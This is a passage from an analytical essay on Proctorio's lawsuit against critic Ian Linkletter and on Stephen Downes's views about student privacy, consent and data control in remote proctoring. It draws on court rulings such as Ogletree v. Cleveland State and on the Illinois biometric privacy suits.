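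### Three questions for the Supreme Court of Canada

A month later the Supreme Court of Canada decided another case under the same Act, Hansman v Neufeld. As the law firm Davies explained in *Canada's Top Court Confirms Anti-SLAPP Motions Protect Speakers, Not Plaintiffs* (2023), courts must dismiss even a potentially valid claim if the public interest in the expression is greater. The ruling was encouraging for Linkletter, but his main difficulty remained, because the British Columbia judges had weighed the value of his links separately from that of his criticism.

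Linkletter applied to the Supreme Court on 19 June 2023. Downes (2023), in *Updates (31)*, reported Linkletter's three questions the same day and wrote that the answer to all of them "should, of course, be 'no'". Echoing Linkletter, Downes said any other answer would change fundamental principles of Canadian internet and copyright law.

The first question was whether sharing a link to a video on a video-sharing website infringes copyright. For an ordinary public video, Downes's answer is hard to dispute. Linkletter's lawyers cited Warman v. Fournier, a 2012 Federal Court decision that linking to material available on the internet is not infringement. But the question omits that these videos were unlisted. Fenlon thought that whether sharing a controlled link counts as publishing the video or only as pointing to it was a novel question, and she left it for a trial. Downes might well have been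 right about unlisted videos too, but his "of course" is too confident.

Linkletter also asked whether it can be a breach of confidence to share information that anyone could find with a simple search. Proctorio disputed the facts behind the question, saying there was no evidence that three of the seven videos were available anywhere else online. Milman noted that nobody disputed that the links themselves were confidential. Answering no to Linkletter's question would not have ended the claim that Milman allowed.

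Downes has a stronger case on the remaining question, whether a suit with "absolutely no evidence of harm" can survive an anti-SLAPP application. Neither court pointed to a lost customer or a student who had used the tweets to cheat, and Linkletter's lawyers said that Proctorio had kept growing. The judges did find some harm in the breach of the barrier, so "absolutely no evidence" is an overstatement. But if a breach of this kind is enough, almost any company that puts its training material behind a login can meet this part of the test when a critic shares that material.

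The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear the case on 11 January 2024 and ordered Linkletter to pay costs. Its one-sentence *Judgment* (2024) gives no reasons, so the refusal doesn't mean that the judges agreed with Fenlon. By then the procedure that was supposed to end weak cases early had taken more than three years, and the trial had not begun.

### Was it an attempt to scare critics?

Downes never set out his case that Proctorio sued Linkletter for criticising it, but his entries suggest what the argument would be. Linkletter was a prominent critic, and Proctorio had put the videos on YouTube itself. The harm looked slight, and a lawsuit was a drastic response when Proctorio could disable the links, as it had done within hours. Proctorio had also acted against other critics, which makes it less likely that it sued only over seven links.

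The other disputes give this some support. Doug Holton of Florida Polytechnic University said Proctorio complained to his bosses after he tweeted about its documentation, although Olsen said nobody at the company knew of such a call. Proctorio also asked the journal Hybrid Pedagogy to retract a critical article by Shea Swauger. The company objected to a claim that it used facial recognition, saying its software only detects whether a face is present. A company is entitled to ask for a correction, but retracting the whole article is a much larger demand.

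Erik Johnson, a computer engineering student at Miami University in Ohio, posted excerpts of Proctorio's code and linked to them in critical tweets. Proctorio used US copyright law to have posts removed. In April 2021 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued Proctorio on his behalf in a federal court in Arizona, and the two sides settled about a year later. The foundation called the settlement a victory for fair use, the American counterpart of fair dealing, while Proctorio stressed in its *Legal Update* that Johnson had withdrawn his lawsuit.

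Downes also noted Proctorio's dispute with Fight for the Future, a group that campaigns against surveillance and ran a satirical website about Proctorio and Olsen. The group's tone was very different from Linkletter's. In its *Proctorio is more invasive than a Proctology exam* (2021), a representative called Olsen "a CEO who likes to intimidate teenagers on social media".

Milman rejected the argument that Proctorio had sued with "the tacit objective of constraining legitimate expression", and noted that Linkletter remained free to give his opinions. Proctorio could also say that Linkletter tweeted the screenshot after it had disabled the links, so disabling them might not have seemed enough. But Milman was deciding a preliminary application, before any trial, and a company can want both to protect its videos and to make an example of a critic. The attempt to bring Linkletter's private communications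 and later criticism into a case about eight tweets fits Downes's explanation better than Proctorio's. Intimidation is a reasonable inference, though the evidence probably doesn't support a stronger claim than Downes's "more likely".

### How the case ended

The lawsuit ended by agreement in mid-November 2025, without a trial. Proctorio submitted a consent dismissal order. Friesen (2025) reported in *Former UBC employee and exam monitoring software company settle lawsuit* that the settlement terms were confidential and that both sides said no money had changed hands. Linkletter told Friesen he felt he had won his life back.

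An injunction remains in force, but Downes, relying on Linkletter's final statement, wrote that it doesn't stop Linkletter from doing anything he wants to do, such as linking to public videos or openly criticizing Proctorio. This is good news for Linkletter, but it also helps Proctorio, which had always described its aim as narrow. However, Proctorio already had this kind of injunction by March 2022, and no later ruling gave it more. Linkletter's own appeals took up much of the time after that, but not the 22 months between the Supreme Court's refusal and the settlement.

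The settlement ends Proctorio's claims over the tweets without establishing whether Linkletter infringed copyright or broke a confidence. No court has ruled that the suit was a SLAPP. Because the terms are confidential, outsiders can't tell who gave up more. The 2022 and 2023 rulings still matter to other people in British Columbia, because under them a company may be able to take a critic to trial for sharing an unlisted link.

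The settlement also did not repay Linkletter. In the statement Downes quoted, Linkletter wrote that the case "cost my life savings ten times over". Donors and UBC's staff association paid for his defence once he no longer could. Someone with the same legal arguments but no donors might have had to give in much earlier, which is the strongest reason to worry for other critics, whatever Proctorio intended.

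In 2022 Downes quoted a Guardian report that several critics of remote proctoring had declined to speak to the newspaper because of an "aura of litigiousness". When Ars Technica told Linkletter's story in November 2025, Downes called the article accurate and even-handed, as far as he could tell, and quoted Linkletter's opinion that Proctorio had wanted a chilling effect "and it worked". The Guardian's account is better evidence, because Linkletter isn't neutral and people rarely explain why they have stayed silent. On appeal, his lawyers had complained that Milman ignored the suit's effect on other people. Fenlon replied that the links added little to his criticism, but she didn't say whether the suit might deter anyone else.

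Critics who kept speaking are easier to count than any who fell silent. Laura Gogia, an analyst interviewed for EdSurge's *A Proctoring Company Tried to Sue an Edtech Critic* (2022), thought the suit had made critics more strategic in public but hadn't stopped them. Linkletter's supporters organized teach-ins and open letters, and by February 2022 they had donated nearly $86,000. UBC's Vancouver Senate restricted the software six months into the case. Linkletter was still giving talks against proctoring in October 2025, a month before Proctorio dropped the suit, and Downes continued to criticize the company by name throughout the case.

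## Privacy, consent and control of student data

Downes has written much more about learning analytics than about exams, and most of his views on student data appear in his writing on analytics. They also apply to proctoring, because a university and a company hold recordings and measurements of the student after an automated exam. He discusses four different issues in these entries and often calls them all "privacy".

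Privacy in the narrow sense concerns what other people can see or find out about a student. Consent is the student's permission for them to do so. Ownership concerns who holds the information and decides where it goes. Limits on use cover what anyone may do with the information, even if the student agreed to its collection. A university can get one of these right and another wrong, for example by asking permission to record an exam and then letting the proctoring company use the video to develop its product.

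### Who should hold the data

Downes is most radical about who should own student data. In about 2014, commenting on the idea of a code of practice for learning analytics, he said the real solution was to return students' information to them. "We shouldn't possess it at all," he wrote. About a year earlier, he had suggested thinking of educational data "in the same terms as health data". Some of it would belong to practitioners and employers, but most of it "needs to be personal and private". He said this did not fit with learning analytics as people were then discussing it.

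The comparison with health supports a weaker conclusion. Clinics keep records on their patients, who rely on confidentiality and on a right to see their files. A university also has to keep some records to confirm who has earned a degree. Downes later took a position that is easier to defend. He complained that a column from Blackboard, which sells learning management systems, left out the right of learners "to know about and manage" the use and distribution of data on their performance, a right that makes sense only if somebody else has the data.

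Downes treats consent mainly as a practical problem. He wrote that anyone can mine a large data set, but asked how to do it when you need "permission from each person before continuing". In the same entry he liked the nuance of a sentence by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who thinks privacy is a right to the "appropriate flow" of personal information rather than a right to control it. Someone who wants students to own their data can't fully agree with her, because ownership is a kind of control.

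In a later entry, Downes said it is "just creepy" to have to give up personal information to learn. The article he was discussing also raised the concern that data on race, religion or depression could influence scholarships. On that point, though, he objected mainly to what people might do with the data, and thought this was what "ought to be wrong".

These views are more useful as a list of protections than as a theory. If students held their own data, the university would have to ask them before each use and they could refuse, which would give consent some force. But if the harm lies mainly in how data is used, it matters less who holds it. A ban on bad uses also doesn't explain what is wrong with filming a student's bedroom when nobody watches the video. Calling the filming "creepy" is a better answer than it seems, since most people would object to a stranger filming their bedroom even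 if nobody watched the result.

### "First-world problems"

In *Ethical Issues in Learning Analytics*, Downes (2020) introduced a draft chapter that listed ethical issues in analytics. He wrote that there is "no simple agreement on ethics" and gave "we're all against surveillance!" as his example of an issue that people wrongly present as clear-cut. He didn't say that he favoured surveillance himself.

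That autumn, in an entry supporting Linkletter, Downes wrote that people who argue for ethics in the running of education, himself included, have to deal with accessibility and inclusion, "and not merely more narrow concerns" such as commodification, market forces and privacy. He added, "perhaps a bit boldly", that these narrower concerns are "very much first-world problems".

Downes has a point about priorities, because being unable to get into a university is a more urgent problem than being filmed by one. But in a proctored exam, access and privacy are often the same problem. Software that can't detect a student's face shuts that student out of the exam, and a student without a private room gives up the most privacy to take it.

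Downes had also made nearly the opposite argument in an early entry. He quoted Inge de Waard's opinion that privacy matters most to minorities and vulnerable groups, and added that outing a gay person can be fatal, "and not just in Uganda". The remark about first-world problems is a reasonable complaint about narrow debates, but it is wrong about who needs privacy.

### A bedroom in Ohio

In February 2021 Aaron Ogletree, a chemistry student at Cleveland State University, was about to take a test at home. Two hours beforehand, a test administrator told him he would have to scan his bedroom with his webcam. According to Cassulo's *Ogletree v. Cleveland State Univ* (2023), he replied that he had tax forms and other confidential documents there and couldn't put them away in time. He did the scan anyway because he didn't want to fail, according to Campus Safety's *Cleveland State Violated Student’s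 Fourth Amendment Right, Judge Rules*. Higher Ed Dive reported that he could have avoided the scan by taking the exam in person, but health problems prevented him from doing so.

Ogletree knew what the university wanted and pointed the camera himself, but he could have refused only by risking his grade. Permission normally means that a person could have said no. Downes (2020) discussed this kind of consent in *Ethical Codes and Learning Analytics*, his survey of professional codes. Writing about Turnitin's use of student essays, he said that companies often take students' work without consent, or with "consent demanded as an educational requirement".

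However, pressure alone doesn't make a requirement unfair. Universities also make students write essays and sit exams they would rather avoid, and can defend this with good reasons. A university needs similar reasons for a room scan, because a student's reluctant agreement doesn't justify it. Scassa (2022) examines remote proctoring in this way, asking whether it is necessary and whether its effects on privacy and human rights are proportionate.

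Ogletree sued, and the court weighed the two sides in a similar way. On 22 August 2022 Judge J. Philip Calabrese ruled that the scan had violated the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. He wrote that the principles protecting the home also apply to "a visual intrusion conducted through remote technology". He found that the student's privacy outweighed the university's interest in discouraging cheating, although the video hadn't captured anything sensitive. Focusing on how data is used, as Downes does, would overlook this violation, because the university was wrong to conduct the scan at all.

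Downes's summary of the ruling, that scanning students' rooms during remote tests "is unconstitutional", is too broad. The scan counted as a search partly because Cleveland State is a public institution, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Federal Court deems university’s use of room scans within the home unconstitutional* explains, and the Fourth Amendment does not bind private universities. The court also left room for less intrusive methods. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Court Rules That Universities Can't Scan Students' Rooms During Remote Testing* (2022) gives lockdown software and AI that detects suspicious movements as examples. Bea would probably not consider the AI less intrusive, since the software had flagged her because of her hair-pulling disorder.

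### Would a research ethics board allow it?

Linkletter argues that proctoring systems "would never pass a human research ethics review" and asks how universities can then force them on students. Downes has some sympathy with this argument. When Anne-Marie Scott observed that universities have a strong culture of ethics review for research but not for their own operations, he called it a "good point".

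His survey describes what a board might look for. The Nuremberg Code, which grew out of the trials of Nazi doctors, requires that research subjects know the purpose, methods and foreseeable hazards of an experiment before they agree to it. Guidelines for educational research add a right to withdraw. A compulsory webcam and a compulsory exam in a hall would both deny students that right, but a university that let students withdraw from every assessment would have no basis for giving them degrees. If Linkletter's argument rests on free consent, it rules out other compulsory assessments as well as proctoring.

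Research boards also ask whether a project is worth its risks and whether a less harmful method would do. Universities could ask the same questions about exam software without giving every student a veto. The British Columbia Institute of Technology, where Linkletter works, already does something similar. Its educational technology committee won't approve a proctoring system without an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a Canadian government procedure that examines bias and automated decisions and requires a plan for reducing harm.

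### Consent in the Illinois lawsuits

In 2022 Downes mentioned class actions against three proctoring companies, Proctorio, Examity and Honorlock. The Proctorio and Examity suits relied on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to get informed written consent before it collects biometric data such as a scan of someone's facial geometry.

Charles Hines sued Proctorio in June 2021, claiming that it had collected students' biometric data without the required consent, profited from the data and disclosed it to others. Proctorio handed over more than 55,000 pages of documents and let an expert hired by Hines's side examine its source code. The two sides then ended the case on 22 August 2022, the day of the room-scan ruling. In Proctorio's *Stipulation of Dismissal* (2022), Hines agreed that he had found no evidence that the company collected biometric data, and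 therefore none that it had failed to get any consent it needed. He can't bring the same claims again, and neither side had to pay the other's costs.

The stipulation is a statement that both parties signed, not a judge's finding. But Hines's side had seen the code, so the stipulation is better evidence than most descriptions by people who haven't. It contradicts a passage about Proctorio using AI for "gaze detection", which Downes quoted in his survey from the Vox article that prompted his comment on exams. According to the stipulation, the software detects whether a forward-looking face is present and doesn't track head or eye movements. Such a program could still detect a student turning away, which may be what the Vox writer meant.

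According to the document, Proctorio encrypts the recordings before they leave the student's computer, and only authorized university staff hold the keys. This protects students from the company, but it does not give them the control over their own data that Downes wants.

Edwards (2021) reported the complaint in which a student named Clarke accused Examity of collecting his biometric data in breach of the Act and keeping it longer than it needed. The outcomes of the Examity and Honorlock suits are unclear. ExamSoft agreed to settle similar claims for over $2.25 million, according to Bursor & Fisher's *ExamSoft Class Action Settlement* (2022), a page by the students' lawyers. Respondus also paid to settle, but insisted in its *BIPA Settlement* that it had done nothing wrong and would have won.

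Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act did not protect every student with a good case. Most public universities in the state are exempt. A judge held that DePaul, a private university, was also exempt under an exception for financial institutions (Bloomberg Law's *DePaul Defeats Biometric Privacy Lawsuit Over Online Proctor* (2022)). A court in Alabama dismissed a case that Illinois students brought against ProctorU, because they had agreed to terms of service that said Alabama law applied and so had given up the Act's protection (Inside Class Actions' *Alabama Federal Court Finds Choice of Law Provision Bars BIPA Privacy Lawsuit* (2022)).

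### More than seventy codes

Downes doubts that there is an accepted set of principles a university could use to determine what it owes its students. For his 2020 survey, he read more than 70 ethical codes, including those for teachers, nurses, journalists, market researchers and AI developers, to test the common assertion that values such as autonomy, privacy and informed consent are at the core of all of them.

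Downes concluded that the codes share no common foundation. Some are based on human rights, others on public trust, the good of society or the needs of the profession. They also conflict with one another, and often list what a professional should consider without specifying what to decide. The Nuremberg Code, for example, requires a full explanation before a person consents, while a code for market researchers requires that people can choose not to take part but still allows some data collection without consent. Downes also notes that 97 per cent of the documents in an earlier survey of AI principles mentioned privacy, but that there was much less agreement about the details.

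The survey is good evidence that the professions have not already settled these questions, but weaker evidence against having common rules. People can agree on a rule for different reasons, so a university could ban room scans without deciding whether privacy is a human right or just good for trust. Downes reports that almost all the codes refer to justice in some form, but he chose not to tabulate which codes contain which values, so a reader can't tell how much they overlap. Even if the professions disagreed completely, that wouldn't show that each of them is right about its own work.

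### The duty of care

Downes's alternative is the duty of care, his term for an approach that bases ethics on relationships and a learned moral sense instead of general rules. He introduced it in a talk in Brazil in November 2019, saying that "there ought to be more than rules". It differs from the legal duty of care, which is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others.

Downes thinks people recognize right and wrong by something like a feeling, which they develop through experience. He compares it to a wine taster's learned ability to tell wines apart, and to the sense of balance that warns someone about to fall. In his view, living among people who treat others well might make a person ethical, but arguments won't. He takes much of this from feminist philosophers of care such as Nel Noddings. But in 2021, commenting on an ethical framework for learning technologists,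 he objected to the idea that the morality of caregivers is innate or universal. He also wondered whether he was capable of the kind of relationship Noddings describes.

In the same comment, Downes asked whether learning technologists should comply if an employer wants a student surveillance system or a "back door" into private student records. He thought ethics should come before the law and institutional policy, and said he had refused when people asked him for lists of course registrations. He also noted that the framework didn't mention privacy.

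Downes sounded less certain the following year. *Ethics, Duty, Care* (Downes, 2022) lists surveillance systems that identify cheating in exams among the field's real dilemmas, along with training for pilots of military drones and software that discriminates against minorities. He had views on all of them, although recent events had "shaken some of them", and he wrote that he wrestled with having "no right answer" to give when his position required one. He had already called the move away from Proctorio the right trend, so he did have a position on proctoring, but he denied that anyone could derive the answer from a principle.

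For an exam, the duty of care would mean asking what it is like for this student to be on camera, and assessing her another way if it is bad for her. This is good advice for a teacher who knows her students. But a teacher may also care about the honest students whom cheating puts at a disadvantage, or about a nursing student's future patients, and she can't work out from the moral sense how to weigh their interests. Downes himself says this sense probably differs from person to person.

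Students' protection would then depend on who taught their course. Ogletree alleged in his lawsuit that Cleveland State already left room scans to its professors' discretion. That discretion failed to protect him, and he had to rely on a constitutional rule instead.

### Rules that students can enforce

In the entry where he said that institutions shouldn't possess student data, Downes also responded to people who want rules. He wrote that those who behave ethically don't need a code, and that those who don't "will either ignore the code or mine it for loopholes". He thought most institutions were either unethical or didn't care.

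Downes has a point. ProctorU's choice of Alabama law was the kind of loophole he had in mind, and some codes of practice exist partly to help data collection go ahead. *Developing a Code of Practice for Learning Analytics* (Sclater, 2016) describes the code that the British charity Jisc developed for universities. Sclater presents ethical and legal objections as "barriers to development of the field" that the code was supposed to address.

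But Downes leaves out everyone between the ethical and the unethical. His own survey includes a good answer from a writer named Gilman, who says that codes are for people who want to do the right thing but don't know what it is. Many instructors who enabled Proctorio in 2020 were probably in that position. Gilman also thinks that a clear standard makes colleagues more likely to notice wrongdoing and act on it.

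The reply also works better against voluntary codes than against laws. People can ignore a code without consequences, but Cleveland State was bound by Judge Calabrese's ruling. Downes draws this distinction in the survey, where he says that the law compels people and penalizes them if they don't comply. He isn't opposed to compulsion. In 2023 he quoted Doug Levin's claim that "nothing short of regulation" would solve the problems with educational technology, and commented, "That's usually the case." He thought licensing bodies for the industry would go too far, but wanted something between that and letting companies regulate themselves, though he didn't say what. A ban on compulsory room scans would be a modest start, and it wouldn't require agreement on the foundations of ethics.

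### AI tools and the data they collect

Since 2024 the argument about forced consent has spread from exams to ordinary coursework. *Cyberethics, Data Surveillance, and the Classroom* argues that a teacher who requires students to use generative AI makes them "consent to corporate surveillance" as a condition of finishing the course. A student may use an AI tool every week and reveal far more to it than she would in an exam, although it doesn't film her bedroom.

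Sloane (2026) thinks the problem goes back to the 1960s. Since then, students have lost power on the boards of public universities, while the technology they have to use has multiplied and its data now feeds AI systems. A greater say in these decisions would help with the problem Downes raised about asking each person's permission, because students who help choose the tools can reject one for everybody, without one student having to risk her grade by refusing it alone. Downes made a related complaint about instructors' AI policies in late 2025, when he found it remarkable that one list of advice didn't even consider "who should make the rules".

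Downes has less patience with the usual warnings about AI. In one recent entry, he said he was desperately looking for something new in them and kept finding advice such as "read the privacy statement". In October 2025 he gave a talk that classified AI applications by their benefits, as an alternative to what he called "risk-based or fear-based" ethics (Downes, 2025, *OLDaily*). He is right that reading the statement does little for a student who has to accept it anyway. But she can't learn what happens to her data from a list of benefits, and some of the fears have turned out to be justified.

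In May 2026 Downes reported that hackers had broken into Instructure, the company behind Canvas. The hackers claimed to have taken data on 231 million people from almost 9,000 schools. He quoted Linkletter, who said the company had been "bragging about their data hoard to investors for years". In a later entry, Downes noted that most people took Instructure's announcement of an "agreement" with the hackers to mean that it had paid a ransom, and he asked what else the company could have done.

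By then it could have done very little, which is a good argument for the position Downes took in about 2014. Consent forms and promises about use don't stop thieves, who can only steal data that an institution or its supplier has kept. Universities have to keep enrolments and grades, but they could delete exam recordings as soon as the grades are final, or not record exams at all.
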